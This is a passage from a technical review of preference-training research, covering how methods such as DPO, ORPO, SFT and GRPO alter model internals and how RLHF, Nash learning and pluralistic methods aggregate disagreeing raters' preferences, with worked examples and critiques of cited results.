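Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied all three tools to PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, GRPO and KTO. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 4B on versions of UltraFeedback. The models had already received some post-training, so the study measures the effect of further preference training.

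The probes used the difference between the activations at the end of the preferred and rejected responses to predict which response was preferred. Preferences were easiest to read in layers somewhat before or somewhat after the middle. The table compares the probe results with the quality of the models' MT-Bench answers, which another model scored out of 10. The probe results for DPO and ORPO apply to Llama and Qwen.

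| Method | Reading preferences from activations | Llama's answers (6.33 before) | Qwen's answers (7.35 before) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KTO | Easier | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| GRPO | Easier | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| PPO | About the same | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| SimPO | About the same | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| DPO | Harder | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| ORPO | Harder | 2.12 | 5.41 |

Judging by the crosscoders, the results in the last two rows seem to have different causes. DPO rotated many of the features that the trained model shared with the original, while ORPO weakened them. Sinha and colleagues conclude that methods with the same purpose can reorganise a model in different ways, and that the effect also depends on the model. In SmolLM3, for instance, ORPO left the feature they tracked about as active as before.

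DPO's changes may not be damage. It made preferences harder to read with a linear probe, but Llama's and Qwen's answers scored slightly higher on MT-Bench. KTO made preferences easier to read without improving either model's answers. A linear probe detects only information in one simple form, so a model may still use information that the probe misses. ORPO's results are hard to interpret because it badly damaged both models, and the changes inside them may be signs of failed training in general.

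The evidence from the sparse autoencoders is weaker still. The paper gives their dictionary size as 4,096 features but tracks features numbered 6,910, 10,154 and 15,132, so at least one part of the description is wrong. Crosscoders are trained to use few features, which can also make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. The team adjusted the training to reduce this effect. They ran no causal tests and warn that the patterns may not hold in models of 70 billion parameters or more.

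### Features under SFT and RL

Shi and colleagues used crosscoders to look for the source of RL's better generalization in the two Qwen models in the table above, with a check on Llama 3.1 8B. Most features had a share near 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT also produced many features with a share above 0.8 and made the model abandon a number of its original features, while RL produced few features with so high a share and made the model abandon few of its original ones.

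The most distinctive features also settled earlier under SFT than under RL. The team listed the top 50 at five points during training. Under SFT the lists overlapped heavily from early on, while under RL consecutive lists had almost nothing in common until near the end. *Value Drifts* found that models' stated positions also settled early under SFT, but the training data here were mathematical, so the similarity doesn't show that values and reasoning skills change by the same process.

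This study did include a causal test. The team collected questions that the RL model answered correctly and the original model got wrong, and looked for features that were more active in the RL model on all five general-knowledge tests. They found 50 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 in the 7-billion-parameter one. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail 14% to 46% of the questions they had got right. Raising them to a high fixed value in the original models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the wrong answers.

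These numbers are less impressive than they look because the team used only questions that the RL models had answered correctly and the original models had answered wrongly. Any disturbance could only lower the RL models' scores, and any change of answer could only raise the original models' scores. OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge questions have four options, so a model that switched at random to one of the other three would correct 33% of its mistakes. The 4-billion-parameter model corrected 36% on OpenBookQA and 33% on ARC-Challenge. The main results include no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would have shown whether the choice of features mattered. The features clearly influence the answers, but the evidence that they carry a general ability to transfer skills is weak.

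### How much a second training run would differ

Two runs of the same training with different random seeds don't produce identical models. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies, including the two above, compare one original model with one trained copy, which makes it impossible to distinguish the effects of the training method from random variation between runs. To separate the two, they repeated each kind of training several times on Qwen3 1.7B.

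They used a sparse autoencoder to find pairs of features, one in layer 14 and one in layer 22, that tend to be active together on 500 ordinary pieces of text, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. They then measured how much training changed this list. The table converts their distance measurements into the number of pairs replaced.

| Training | Original model against trained model | Trained model against a rerun |
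| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT, Qwen3 1.7B | 294–317 | 175–194 |
| SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | 226–231 | 112–130 |
| DPO, Qwen3 1.7B | 161–181 | 154–170 |
| GRPO, Qwen3 1.7B | 172–197 | 180–201 |

SFT changed the list clearly more than a rerun did in both models, but the difference between two runs could account for more than half of the apparent effect on Qwen. The effect of DPO was at the edge of what the method could detect. After 12 training steps, 3 of 4 runs stood out from the reruns, compared with 1 of 4 after 29 steps and 3 of 4 after 60. The team detected no effect of GRPO, although the GRPO models had become better at their task. GRPO may still have changed the models internally, because a change shared by all the runs could be too small for this measure or outside what it covers.

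The number of reruns limits how certain such a result can be. If SFT had no effect beyond the variation between reruns, the original model would be like a fifth run, with a one-in-five chance of being the odd one out. Four runs therefore can't give a p-value below 0.2, however large the gap. The team later trained 20 SFT models, and all of them stood out, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 1 in 21.

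The difference between SFT and DPO doesn't depend on this limit in the same way. After 29 steps each, all four SFT models had moved further than all four DPO models, a separation that would happen by chance only once in 35 times. But DPO's learning rate was a tenth of SFT's. In *Value Drifts*, DPO moved most, but it also had the higher learning rate, so neither study shows that the loss alone caused the difference.

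Larger public models show a consistent pattern, though their training runs were not repeated. Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, has a public copy from each stage of training. On the same measure of distance, where 0 means identical lists and 1 means no overlap, SFT moved the model by 0.33, DPO by a further 0.20, and the final RL stage by 0.04 or 0.09, depending on the algorithm.

It is less clear what the SFT signature consists of. The training data were 900 examples of how to call software functions, and most of the weight in the pairs that disappeared involved a single feature that responds to numbers, spaces and markup. The signature may partly reflect how narrow the data were. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training on a narrow subject shifts the activations even on the first few words of unrelated text, enough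 for researchers to identify the subject. According to Chen and colleagues, mixing in ordinary pre-training text largely removes these traces.

They also tested on 4,816 new prompts whether the changed features affect behaviour. Disrupting the features that appeared only in the SFT model's list changed its output 12 times as much on average as disrupting random ones, and 3.5 times as much at the median. But if SFT had created a new mechanism, disrupting these features should have a larger effect after SFT than before, relative to disrupting the features found only in the original model's list. The relative effect was smaller after SFT at two of the three list sizes, and the third size failed a check on the method. The team therefore claims that SFT reproducibly changes which features are active together, but not that the model computes its answers differently.

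## How one alignment target treats people who disagree

RLHF and DPO normally pool the choices of many raters to produce one model for everybody. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that RLHF largely avoids the question of how to reconcile people who disagree. Pooling their choices still resolves the disagreement in a particular way, which a small calculation can show.

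Suppose 60% of raters place response C to the care-home question (set out both sides) two reward units above response A (respect the refusal), and the other 40% place A two units above C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters in the first group pick C 88.1% of the time and raters in the second group pick it 11.9% of the time. C's overall share of wins is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.576

A single reward model matches this with a reward gap of ln(0.576/0.424), or 0.31, in favour of C. Every rater has a gap of 2, but the reward model learns the same gap as it would from raters who were all nearly indifferent. If the reference model gave A and C equal probability, RLHF with β = 1 would give C 58%. Trained on either group alone, it would give that group's favourite 88%.

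More labels of the same kind don't help, because a population in which everyone placed C 0.31 above A would produce the same win rate. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of rater, and that identifying them takes rankings of three or more responses.

Much of the shrinkage comes from averaging, since the mean gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. The further drop to 0.31 occurs because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens for large gaps, so strong preferences count for less than they would in an average. This can reverse which response ranks higher. If 30% of raters placed C four units above A and 70% placed A one unit above C, C would be 0.5 units ahead on average, but A would win 51.7% of the comparisons and get the higher reward.

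### Reward learning as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard reward learning on pooled choices ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating the others. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate scores a point for every rival that voter places below it.

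The reason is short. Let p(y, y′) be the share of comparisons that y wins against y′. Where the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest, its slope with respect to every reward is zero, which requires

Σ σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ p(y, y′)

for each response y. Both sums run over all responses y′, counting y against itself as a half. The right side is proportional to y's Borda count, and the left side rises with r(y), so a higher count always means a higher reward.

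*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the result is odd. Of five people choosing a colour, two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

| | Against red | Against blue | Against green | Borda score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | | 2 votes | 5 votes | 7 |
| Blue | 3 votes | | 3 votes | 6 |
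| Green | 0 votes | 2 votes | | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five voters rank blue first. Fitting Bradley-Terry rewards to these votes puts red about 0.3 above blue, so the reward model predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, but the actual figure is 40%. If green, which nobody ranks first, were removed, blue would win by three votes to two.

Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the three who like blue claimed to prefer green to red, the scores would be 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red.

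The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Of these, uniform sampling matters most. If some responses come up more often than others, each opponent counts in proportion to how often it appears, and red then beats blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. Developers often draw the responses from the model they are training, so what that model tends to produce affects which human preferences win. Even when every pair is compared equally often, reward learning can go against the majority, as the colour example shows and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) also finds.

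Real reward models don't score each response independently either. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show that a model with cruder internal features loses information because it represents some different responses identically, while richer features expose more disagreements that no single score can fit. Suppose a third of raters rank the care-home responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. To fit all three results, A's reward would have to exceed B's by ln 2, B's would have to exceed C's by ln 2, and C's would have to exceed A's by ln 2, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three the same reward, so RLHF leaves the reference model unchanged. They also show that DPO faces the same trade-off.

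They also cite a proof that RLHF respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each pair. The "majority" on each pair is then presumably one person, which makes the result less reassuring.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even when raters disagree, the Borda order matches the order of average utility if their departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The two orders can differ when some responses divide people more than others. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants whose mostly well-off users would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. RLHF then trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which saves the majority a little time but may leave poorer students unable to afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic algorithm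 can always recover the order of average utilities from raters' comparisons, even with unlimited data.

### The impossibility theorem in MaxMin-RLHF

Average utility can also hide a badly served minority. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measure how much a particular group loses when everyone shares one reward. For a group u, they score a policy by F_u(π), the usual RLHF objective with the group's own reward in place of the pooled one. The group's alignment gap is the difference between the best possible score, from a policy π_u trained for that group alone, and the score of the policy trained on pooled preferences:

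gap = F_u(π_u) − F_u(π_RLHF)

Their theorem gives a minimum for this gap:

gap ≥ [λ / (64 β² L D²)] × ε(1 − η)

Here η is the group's share of the raters, and λ, L and D are constants that depend on the reward model's features and the policy. ε measures how distinctive the group is. It is the distance between the group's choices and those of some comparison group, minus the largest distance between any other group and that comparison group. With only two groups, ε is the distance between them, which for the 60/40 raters is 0.881 − 0.119, or 0.76. The minimum gap therefore grows as a group becomes smaller or more unusual. The outline of the proof squares the difference in rewards, which would give ε²(1 − η)² instead of ε(1 − η), a weaker bound but still above zero.

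"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because the comparison is with a policy made for one group. Two groups with different ideal policies can't both have a gap of zero under any shared policy, however the developer trained it. In the 60/40 example, with β = 1 and a reference model that gives A and C equal probability, the gaps are:

| Policy | Gap for the 60% | Gap for the 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
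| RLHF on pooled preferences | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Equal probability for A and C | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| RLHF on the majority's preferences alone | 0 | 1.52 |

No shared policy can bring the larger of the two gaps below 0.43. Pooling the preferences this way therefore accounts for only 0.17 of the minority's 0.60 gap, and the other 0.43 comes from sharing a model.

A group can quickly lose influence over a reward model as its share of the raters shrinks. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with conflicting preferences, then trained one reward model on data from both. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. This fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42%, worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large. Accuracy for the first group stayed between 72% and 73%.

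In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated raters cared only about positive film reviews and 20% only about short ones. RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, even though a review can easily be both short and positive. The team's method, which trains for whichever group is worst off, satisfied both groups.

### Distortion and its worst cases

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask a more modest question, which is whether these methods at least serve people well on average. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and assume that the user chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry model:

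P(user picks y over y′) = σ(s × [u(y) − u(y′)])

The number s is how sharply users choose. (The paper calls it β, but it has nothing to do with the weight on the KL penalty.) An alignment method's distortion is then

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model

in the worst case over all populations, with unlimited data. When there is a limit on KL divergence, the best achievable policy has to respect it too. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of what they could have had.

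Unlike RLHF, Nash learning from human feedback doesn't fit a reward. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the colour example, with no KL limit, it always answers blue. When three responses beat each other in a circle by equal margins, it gives each a third of the probability. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
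| --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about s for large s, and at most about s²/4 | Can grow exponentially with s |
| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about s/2 | At least about s/2 |

The exact distortion for Nash learning is (s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ)/(1 − e⁻ˢ). If users pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, s is ln 99, or 4.6, and the distortion is 2.34. The upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit is the square of that, 5.5.

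Even the best method can't reach 1, because the comparisons may not show which response has the highest average utility. Suppose 19% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and all the others 0, while 81% give the special response 0 and all the others 0.1. The special response has an average utility of 0.19 and the others 0.08. But with s at 4.6, the minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one and every comparison comes out at almost exactly 50%, so no method can identify the special response from the data.

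RLHF's exponential distortion has a different cause. This example adapts the paper's proof, again with s at 4.6. The reference model writes P and Q equally often and almost never writes R.

| Response | Utility for 96% of users | Utility for 4% of users | Average utility | Wins against R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | |

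Users prefer response P to response Q 70% of the time. But if a third response, R, appears in the comparison data hundreds of times as often as P or Q, the rewards for P and Q depend almost entirely on how often each beats R, and Q beats it slightly more often. The KL limit keeps the model from moving to R, which leaves P and Q, and RLHF favors Q even though its average utility is about a fifth of P's. Nash learning avoids this by using the direct comparison between P and Q.

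This example needs comparison data that differ greatly from what the model writes. That can happen when developers reuse public datasets, such as PRISM, which has responses from 21 models, but it's less likely when they sample pairs from the model they are about to tune. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion is when the comparison data and the model's responses have the same distribution. They prove that the distortion has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently.

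The theorems show that the worst case is possible, but not how often it happens. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a method that recovers the direction of average utility under additional assumptions, so real populations may be easier than the theorems suggest. The best measurements so far come from *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, by Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026). They used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, with choices that always followed the ratings. In that case, s and the theoretical bound are both infinite, but the measured distortion of Nash learning for the worst-served group was only 1.28.

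That is reassuring about average quality, but serving the four coffees at random gave the worst-served group 1.12. Training on everyone's preferences raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than no training. The experiment didn't include RLHF, and choosing between four coffees is much simpler than choosing between essays on abortion.

A method can also have low distortion and still ignore a minority completely. Without a KL limit, Nash learning would always give response C to the 60/40 population, so the 40% who strongly prefer A would never see A.

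### What sampling and copying do with the same disagreement

Best-of-n and guided decoding usually score outputs with a reward model trained on pooled comparisons, so they inherit its ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that any technique that searches for the highest reward ends up at the Borda winner. If a model wrote red, blue and green equally often and the reward model ranked red first, best-of-4 would return red 80% of the time.

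Best-of-n can make things worse for a minority because it ignores the size of the gap between two rewards, whereas a gap of 0.31 produces only a weak preference under RLHF. If the reference model gives A and C equal probability, RLHF with β = 1 returns C 58% of the time. Best-of-4 returns C whenever it appears among the four samples, which is 94% of the time. Guided decoding with exact scores and a weight of 1 would match RLHF's 58%, and a larger weight would bring it closer to best-of-n.

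A written principle in a prompt avoids the Borda count because nobody pools votes. Instead, whoever writes the prompt settles the disagreement in advance.

Plain SFT treats disagreement differently. If 60% of demonstrators write C and 40% write A, ideal SFT gives C 60% of the time and A 40%. This amounts to picking a demonstrator at random and giving that person's answer, a rule social choice theorists call random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove, in a model where utility is a weighted sum of features, that random dictatorship gives nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. The same is true of ideal SFT on a single prompt, because a demonstrator controls only their own share of the examples and can do no better than to write the answer they want.

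The mixture preserves minority views, but it doesn't necessarily serve people better. If users are split in the same way as the demonstrators, they get their preferred answer 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time on average. A model that always answered C would satisfy the same 60% of users every time and never the rest. The mixture is also fragile, because a system that always picks the most likely answer would return C every time, and later preference training can change the proportions.

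The mix of views a model learns from SFT depends on who or what wrote the training examples, whether a few dozen contractors or another model, and it may not match the views of any public. SFT reproduces a lopsided mix, such as the one in the WildChat or Alpaca examples in *Value Drifts*, as faithfully as it would reproduce the views of a representative sample of citizens.

### Whether every preference should count

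Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should first train models to a fixed floor and adapt to different people only above it. They reject the starting point assumed so far, that every preference has a claim to be represented. The floor has one objective, competence, and three constraints on how a model may pursue it: factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A model can't break a constraint to get a better result, so it may not lie to a patient even when the lie would help the patient recover.

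They allow a good deal of variation above the floor. They think a model should adapt its language and its assumptions about local law, and they endorse Overton pluralism on real trade-offs, such as independence against family duty. They reject representing values that violate the floor. They cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and surveys in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that taking a bribe is never justifiable. Some of their other evidence is weaker. For example, 68% of Europeans agree that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but people can believe this and still disapprove.

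Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiments offer some support for putting a safety floor first. They trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which half the labels reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model trained on both kinds scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. When safety labels are pooled with others, the others can outweigh them. LARA avoids this by measuring harm separately and setting a limit on it.

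Pluralists can reply that the floor comes from a particular culture, and that calling it objective only hides whose values it contains. Kazeev and Phan concede that their view belongs to a tradition, but argue that each part of the floor can be judged by something other than popularity: accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

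This defence works well for accuracy but less well for the cases they care most about. Physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and 67 countries criminalise gay sex, so requiring lawfulness doesn't rule out physical punishment and might even favour enforcing laws against gay sex. They could appeal to competence, since physical punishment harms children's development. But they also say that the user's goal determines which results count, and a parent's goal may be obedience. To exclude these values reliably, the floor would need something like a right not to be harmed, which is a moral commitment without the external measure they require.

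Pluralists already accept limits too. Sorensen and colleagues restrict Overton pluralism to reasonable answers, as Kazeev and Phan acknowledge. The remaining dispute is over how much the floor should contain, who decides, and whether it comes before representation or only corrects it afterwards. Even an agreed floor would leave most of the problem unsolved. It would stop a model from helping a son forge his mother's signature on the care-home papers, but responses A, B and C would all pass, and developers would still need a way to choose among them for a family that disagrees.

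## How each family serves several value targets

When people want different answers, a developer can keep one model for everybody and change how training weighs their preferences, or let the answers differ from person to person. RLHF researchers have mostly taken the first approach, while supervised and inference-time methods more often let the answers differ.

### Several rewards in place of one

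A single pooled reward hides disagreement, so RLHF methods for several groups usually start by learning several rewards. MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, does this without knowing who belongs to which group. It assigns each rater to whichever reward model best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats. With 60 raters simulated by GPT-4, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds, although the team had to specify the number of groups in advance. The method then looks for the policy that maximises

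(lowest group average of r_u(x, y) under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r_u is the reward of group u. At each step, PPO trains towards the reward of the group that is currently worst off.

Suppose again that 60% of raters score response C (set out both sides) two reward units above A (respect the refusal), 40% score A two units above C, and the reference model gives each response a probability of 50%. If each group gives its preferred response a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 0, MaxMin keeps both probabilities at 50%. It would do the same if the minority were 1% of raters, because group size doesn't appear in the objective.

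The result also depends on each reward model's zero point, which the comparisons can't determine. Adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry reward doesn't change the predicted preferences, so the minority's reward model could equally well score A at 3 and C at 1. The minority would then look better off, and with β = 1 the optimum would give C 75%. Developers therefore need a common zero point, such as each group's average reward under the reference model.

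Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu 2 7B with three pairs of simulated groups. The table gives win rates against the original model for each group, as judged by GPT-4.

| Groups | MaxMin | One reward, equal groups | One reward, 10 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair 1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Pair 2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Pair 3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

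MaxMin's large gains are over a reward trained on lopsided data. The middle column is the fairer comparison because MaxMin's own raters were split evenly. MaxMin is ahead there in all six cases, but by at most 8 points, and each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points because there were only 50 test prompts.

A developer who thinks that size should count can aim for proportionality instead. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want each response to appear about as often as people rank it first. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal those shares, but they do limit them. Everyone who ranks a response first picks it in every comparison, so its share of first places can't exceed its worst result:

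u(y) = lowest P(y beats y′) over all other responses y′

The method then sets π(y) = u(y) / Σ u. In the earlier vote on colours, two of five people ranked red first and three ranked blue first. The worst results are 0.4 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0 for green, so the policy returns red 40% of the time and blue 60%, matching their shares of first places. Blue's supporters also no longer gain by lying. Pretending to prefer green to red made blue the Borda winner, but under this method it would cut blue's share from 60% to 43%.

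The match isn't always exact. If half the raters rank the care-home responses A, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, A, every pairwise comparison is a tie. The method then gives each response a third, although nobody ranks C first. No method could detect this from the comparisons alone, because raters split equally among all six possible rankings would produce the same ties.

Kim and colleagues tested the proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Every film received at least 49% of its fair share, compared with a minimum of 0% under RLHF with no KL penalty. However, the method's choices were less popular, beating a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for RLHF. They found the same trade-off when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about favourite colours. On more ordinary prompts, the method differed less from DPO. For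 answers in different styles, the worst-served group got 50% of its fair share, compared with 38% under DPO. For answers at different levels of expertise, it got 14%, compared with 13% under DPO.

Both methods still produce one policy. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep several rewards and train a separate policy on each. They give reward r_j a weight α_j and require that, for each pair of responses, the total weight of the rewards favouring one response match the share of annotators who favour it:

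error = average of [Σ α_j × 1(r_j(y₁) > r_j(y₂)) − share preferring y₁]²

The term 1(…) is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If 60% of annotators prefer C to A, one reward that ranks C higher has an error of 0.16, while two opposed rewards with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have no error. The team proves that the number of rewards needed grows only in proportion to 1/error. In practice, they add one reward at a time and train each on the disagreement that the earlier rewards don't explain.

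On four datasets, ensembles of two to four rewards had a lower error on new prompts than any single reward could, and the benefit levelled off at about six. This was a fairly easy test, because the error counts only which response a reward ranks higher. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a gap of 0.41 between C and A would also predict a 60% share. The ensemble adds policies with distinct outlooks, whereas a single reward would produce one model that is nearly indifferent. A developer can show the user all the policies' answers (Overton pluralism), let the user pick a policy (steerable pluralism), or draw one at random by weight (distributional pluralism).

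### A separate model for each group

Supervised methods can serve groups separately by training one model on each group's data. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with DPO in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses on five qualities. The prompts were all about gender, and the responses came from a model without safety training. People who rated the same response disagreed in about 85% of cases.

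Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than points on the scale.

The team then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher on the same measure than those trained on Black participants'.

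The choice of raters therefore changes the model slightly. This doesn't show that each group got a model that suits it better, because GPT-4o-mini scored all the models by the same standard. Black participants might find the model trained on their own ratings more emotionally aware than the other. To find out, the researchers would have to ask each group to rate both models.

Demographic groups are also a crude way to divide people by values. Within each group, agreement about toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, inferred a short written "value profile" for each rater from that person's past judgements and grouped raters by profile. These groups predicted judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups. The profiles are readable by people and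 kept more than 70% of the predictive information in the past judgements.

Ali and colleagues also varied how they prepared the ratings. The table shows how much each version lowered toxicity, using everyone's ratings.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
| --- | --- |
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| All ratings, two-point scale without neutral ones | −0.198 |
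| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The team concludes that disagreement is informative and that keeping it makes a model safer. The amount of data may explain part of the result. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 different responses, so any method that keeps one label per response discards most of the ratings, and the raters agreed completely on only about 15% of responses. The two-point scale also lost its neutral ratings. Averaging did much better than majority voting, which is better evidence for the team's conclusion because both methods keep one label per response. Lower toxicity in a single model is a benefit of using everyone's ratings, but it doesn't show that the model serves people who disagree.

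Training one model on both toxicity and emotional awareness lowered toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.243 for training on toxicity alone. The combined training also showed no clear gain in emotional awareness over training on either quality alone.

### One model that reads a stated target

Developers can also make the value target part of the model's input. They add a description p of a person or a set of values to each prompt x and train π(y | x, p) instead of π(y | x). The same care-home question can then appear twice in the data, with A as the preferred answer for someone who puts independence first and B for someone who puts safety first. If the model learns how the answer depends on p, it can answer for descriptions it never saw in training.

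Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a large improvement from this approach in *MVPBench*. They started with PRISM, whose participants had said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as creativity, factuality and safety. GPT-4o then wrote questions for each participant, each with one answer that fitted the person's stated preferences and one written to contradict them. This produced 24,020 questions for 1,500 people in 75 countries. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B with DPO on the questions and profiles raised its "preference alignment" from 44.08% to 99.60%.

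That figure says little about how well the model serves people. It counts the pairs for which

ln π(y_w) − ln π(y_l) > ln π_ref(y_w) − ln π_ref(y_l)

where y_w is the fitting answer and y_l the contradicting one. A model passes if training moved it in the right direction at all. If the fitting answer rose from 1% to 2% and the other fell from 99% to 98%, the pair would count as aligned. The starting figure is also puzzling, because an untrained model equals its reference and should score 0% by this definition.

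The other results are much less impressive. The share of generated answers that closely matched the fitting answer in meaning rose from 5.9% to 26.6%. On a separate preference dataset, the first measure rose from 50.5% to 54.9%.

It's also unclear whether the model can serve new people. Liang and colleagues describe the test set only as a subset of the benchmark and don't mention keeping its users out of the training data. Each person has 16 questions on average, so a random split would put nearly everyone in both the training and test sets. The model may not even need the profiles, since an answer that GPT-4o wrote to be unsatisfactory may look bad to anyone. Swapping two people's profiles would test this, because the model's preferences should change with the profiles if it uses them.

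### Values in the prompt, and scores in place of a prompt

A developer can also describe the target in the prompt of a model that never had this kind of training. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared that with a more structured method, few-shot comparative regression. In the structured method, the language model reads all candidate responses together and scores each on every attribute in the target, using five similar scored examples as a guide. A simple formula then selects the response whose scores are closest to the target.

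Suppose the scores for independence and safety are (0.9, 0.2) for response A, (0.2, 0.9) for B and (0.6, 0.6) for C. For a person whose target is (1, 0), the distances are 0.22, 1.20 and 0.72, so the system picks A. For a target of (0.5, 0.5), the distances are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.14, so it picks C. The model scores each response only once, and a new target only requires recalculating the distances.

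The team tested both methods on moral questions labelled with six values, such as care, loyalty and authority, and on general requests labelled with five qualities, such as helpfulness and length. The table shows how often each method chose the response closest to the target. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Test | Model | Target in the prompt | Comparative regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
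| Moral questions | Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral questions | Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| General requests | Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| General requests | Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Regression did best in every comparison, but most of its results are still close to chance. On general requests, prompting fell to chance when the target named all five qualities. It also did badly when the target called for low values on everything, because the models kept choosing the "good" response. Regression was less prone to this because the formula, not the model, makes the choice. Its scores and written reasons also let a user see why it chose a response. However, it can only choose among responses that something else has written.

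### Several rewards during decoding

Guided decoding can handle several rewards by adding up the expected future value of each one, multiplied by a weight that users can change between queries. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the max-min objective to guided decoding, so that the decoder prioritizes whichever objective is doing worst and no one has to supply weights.

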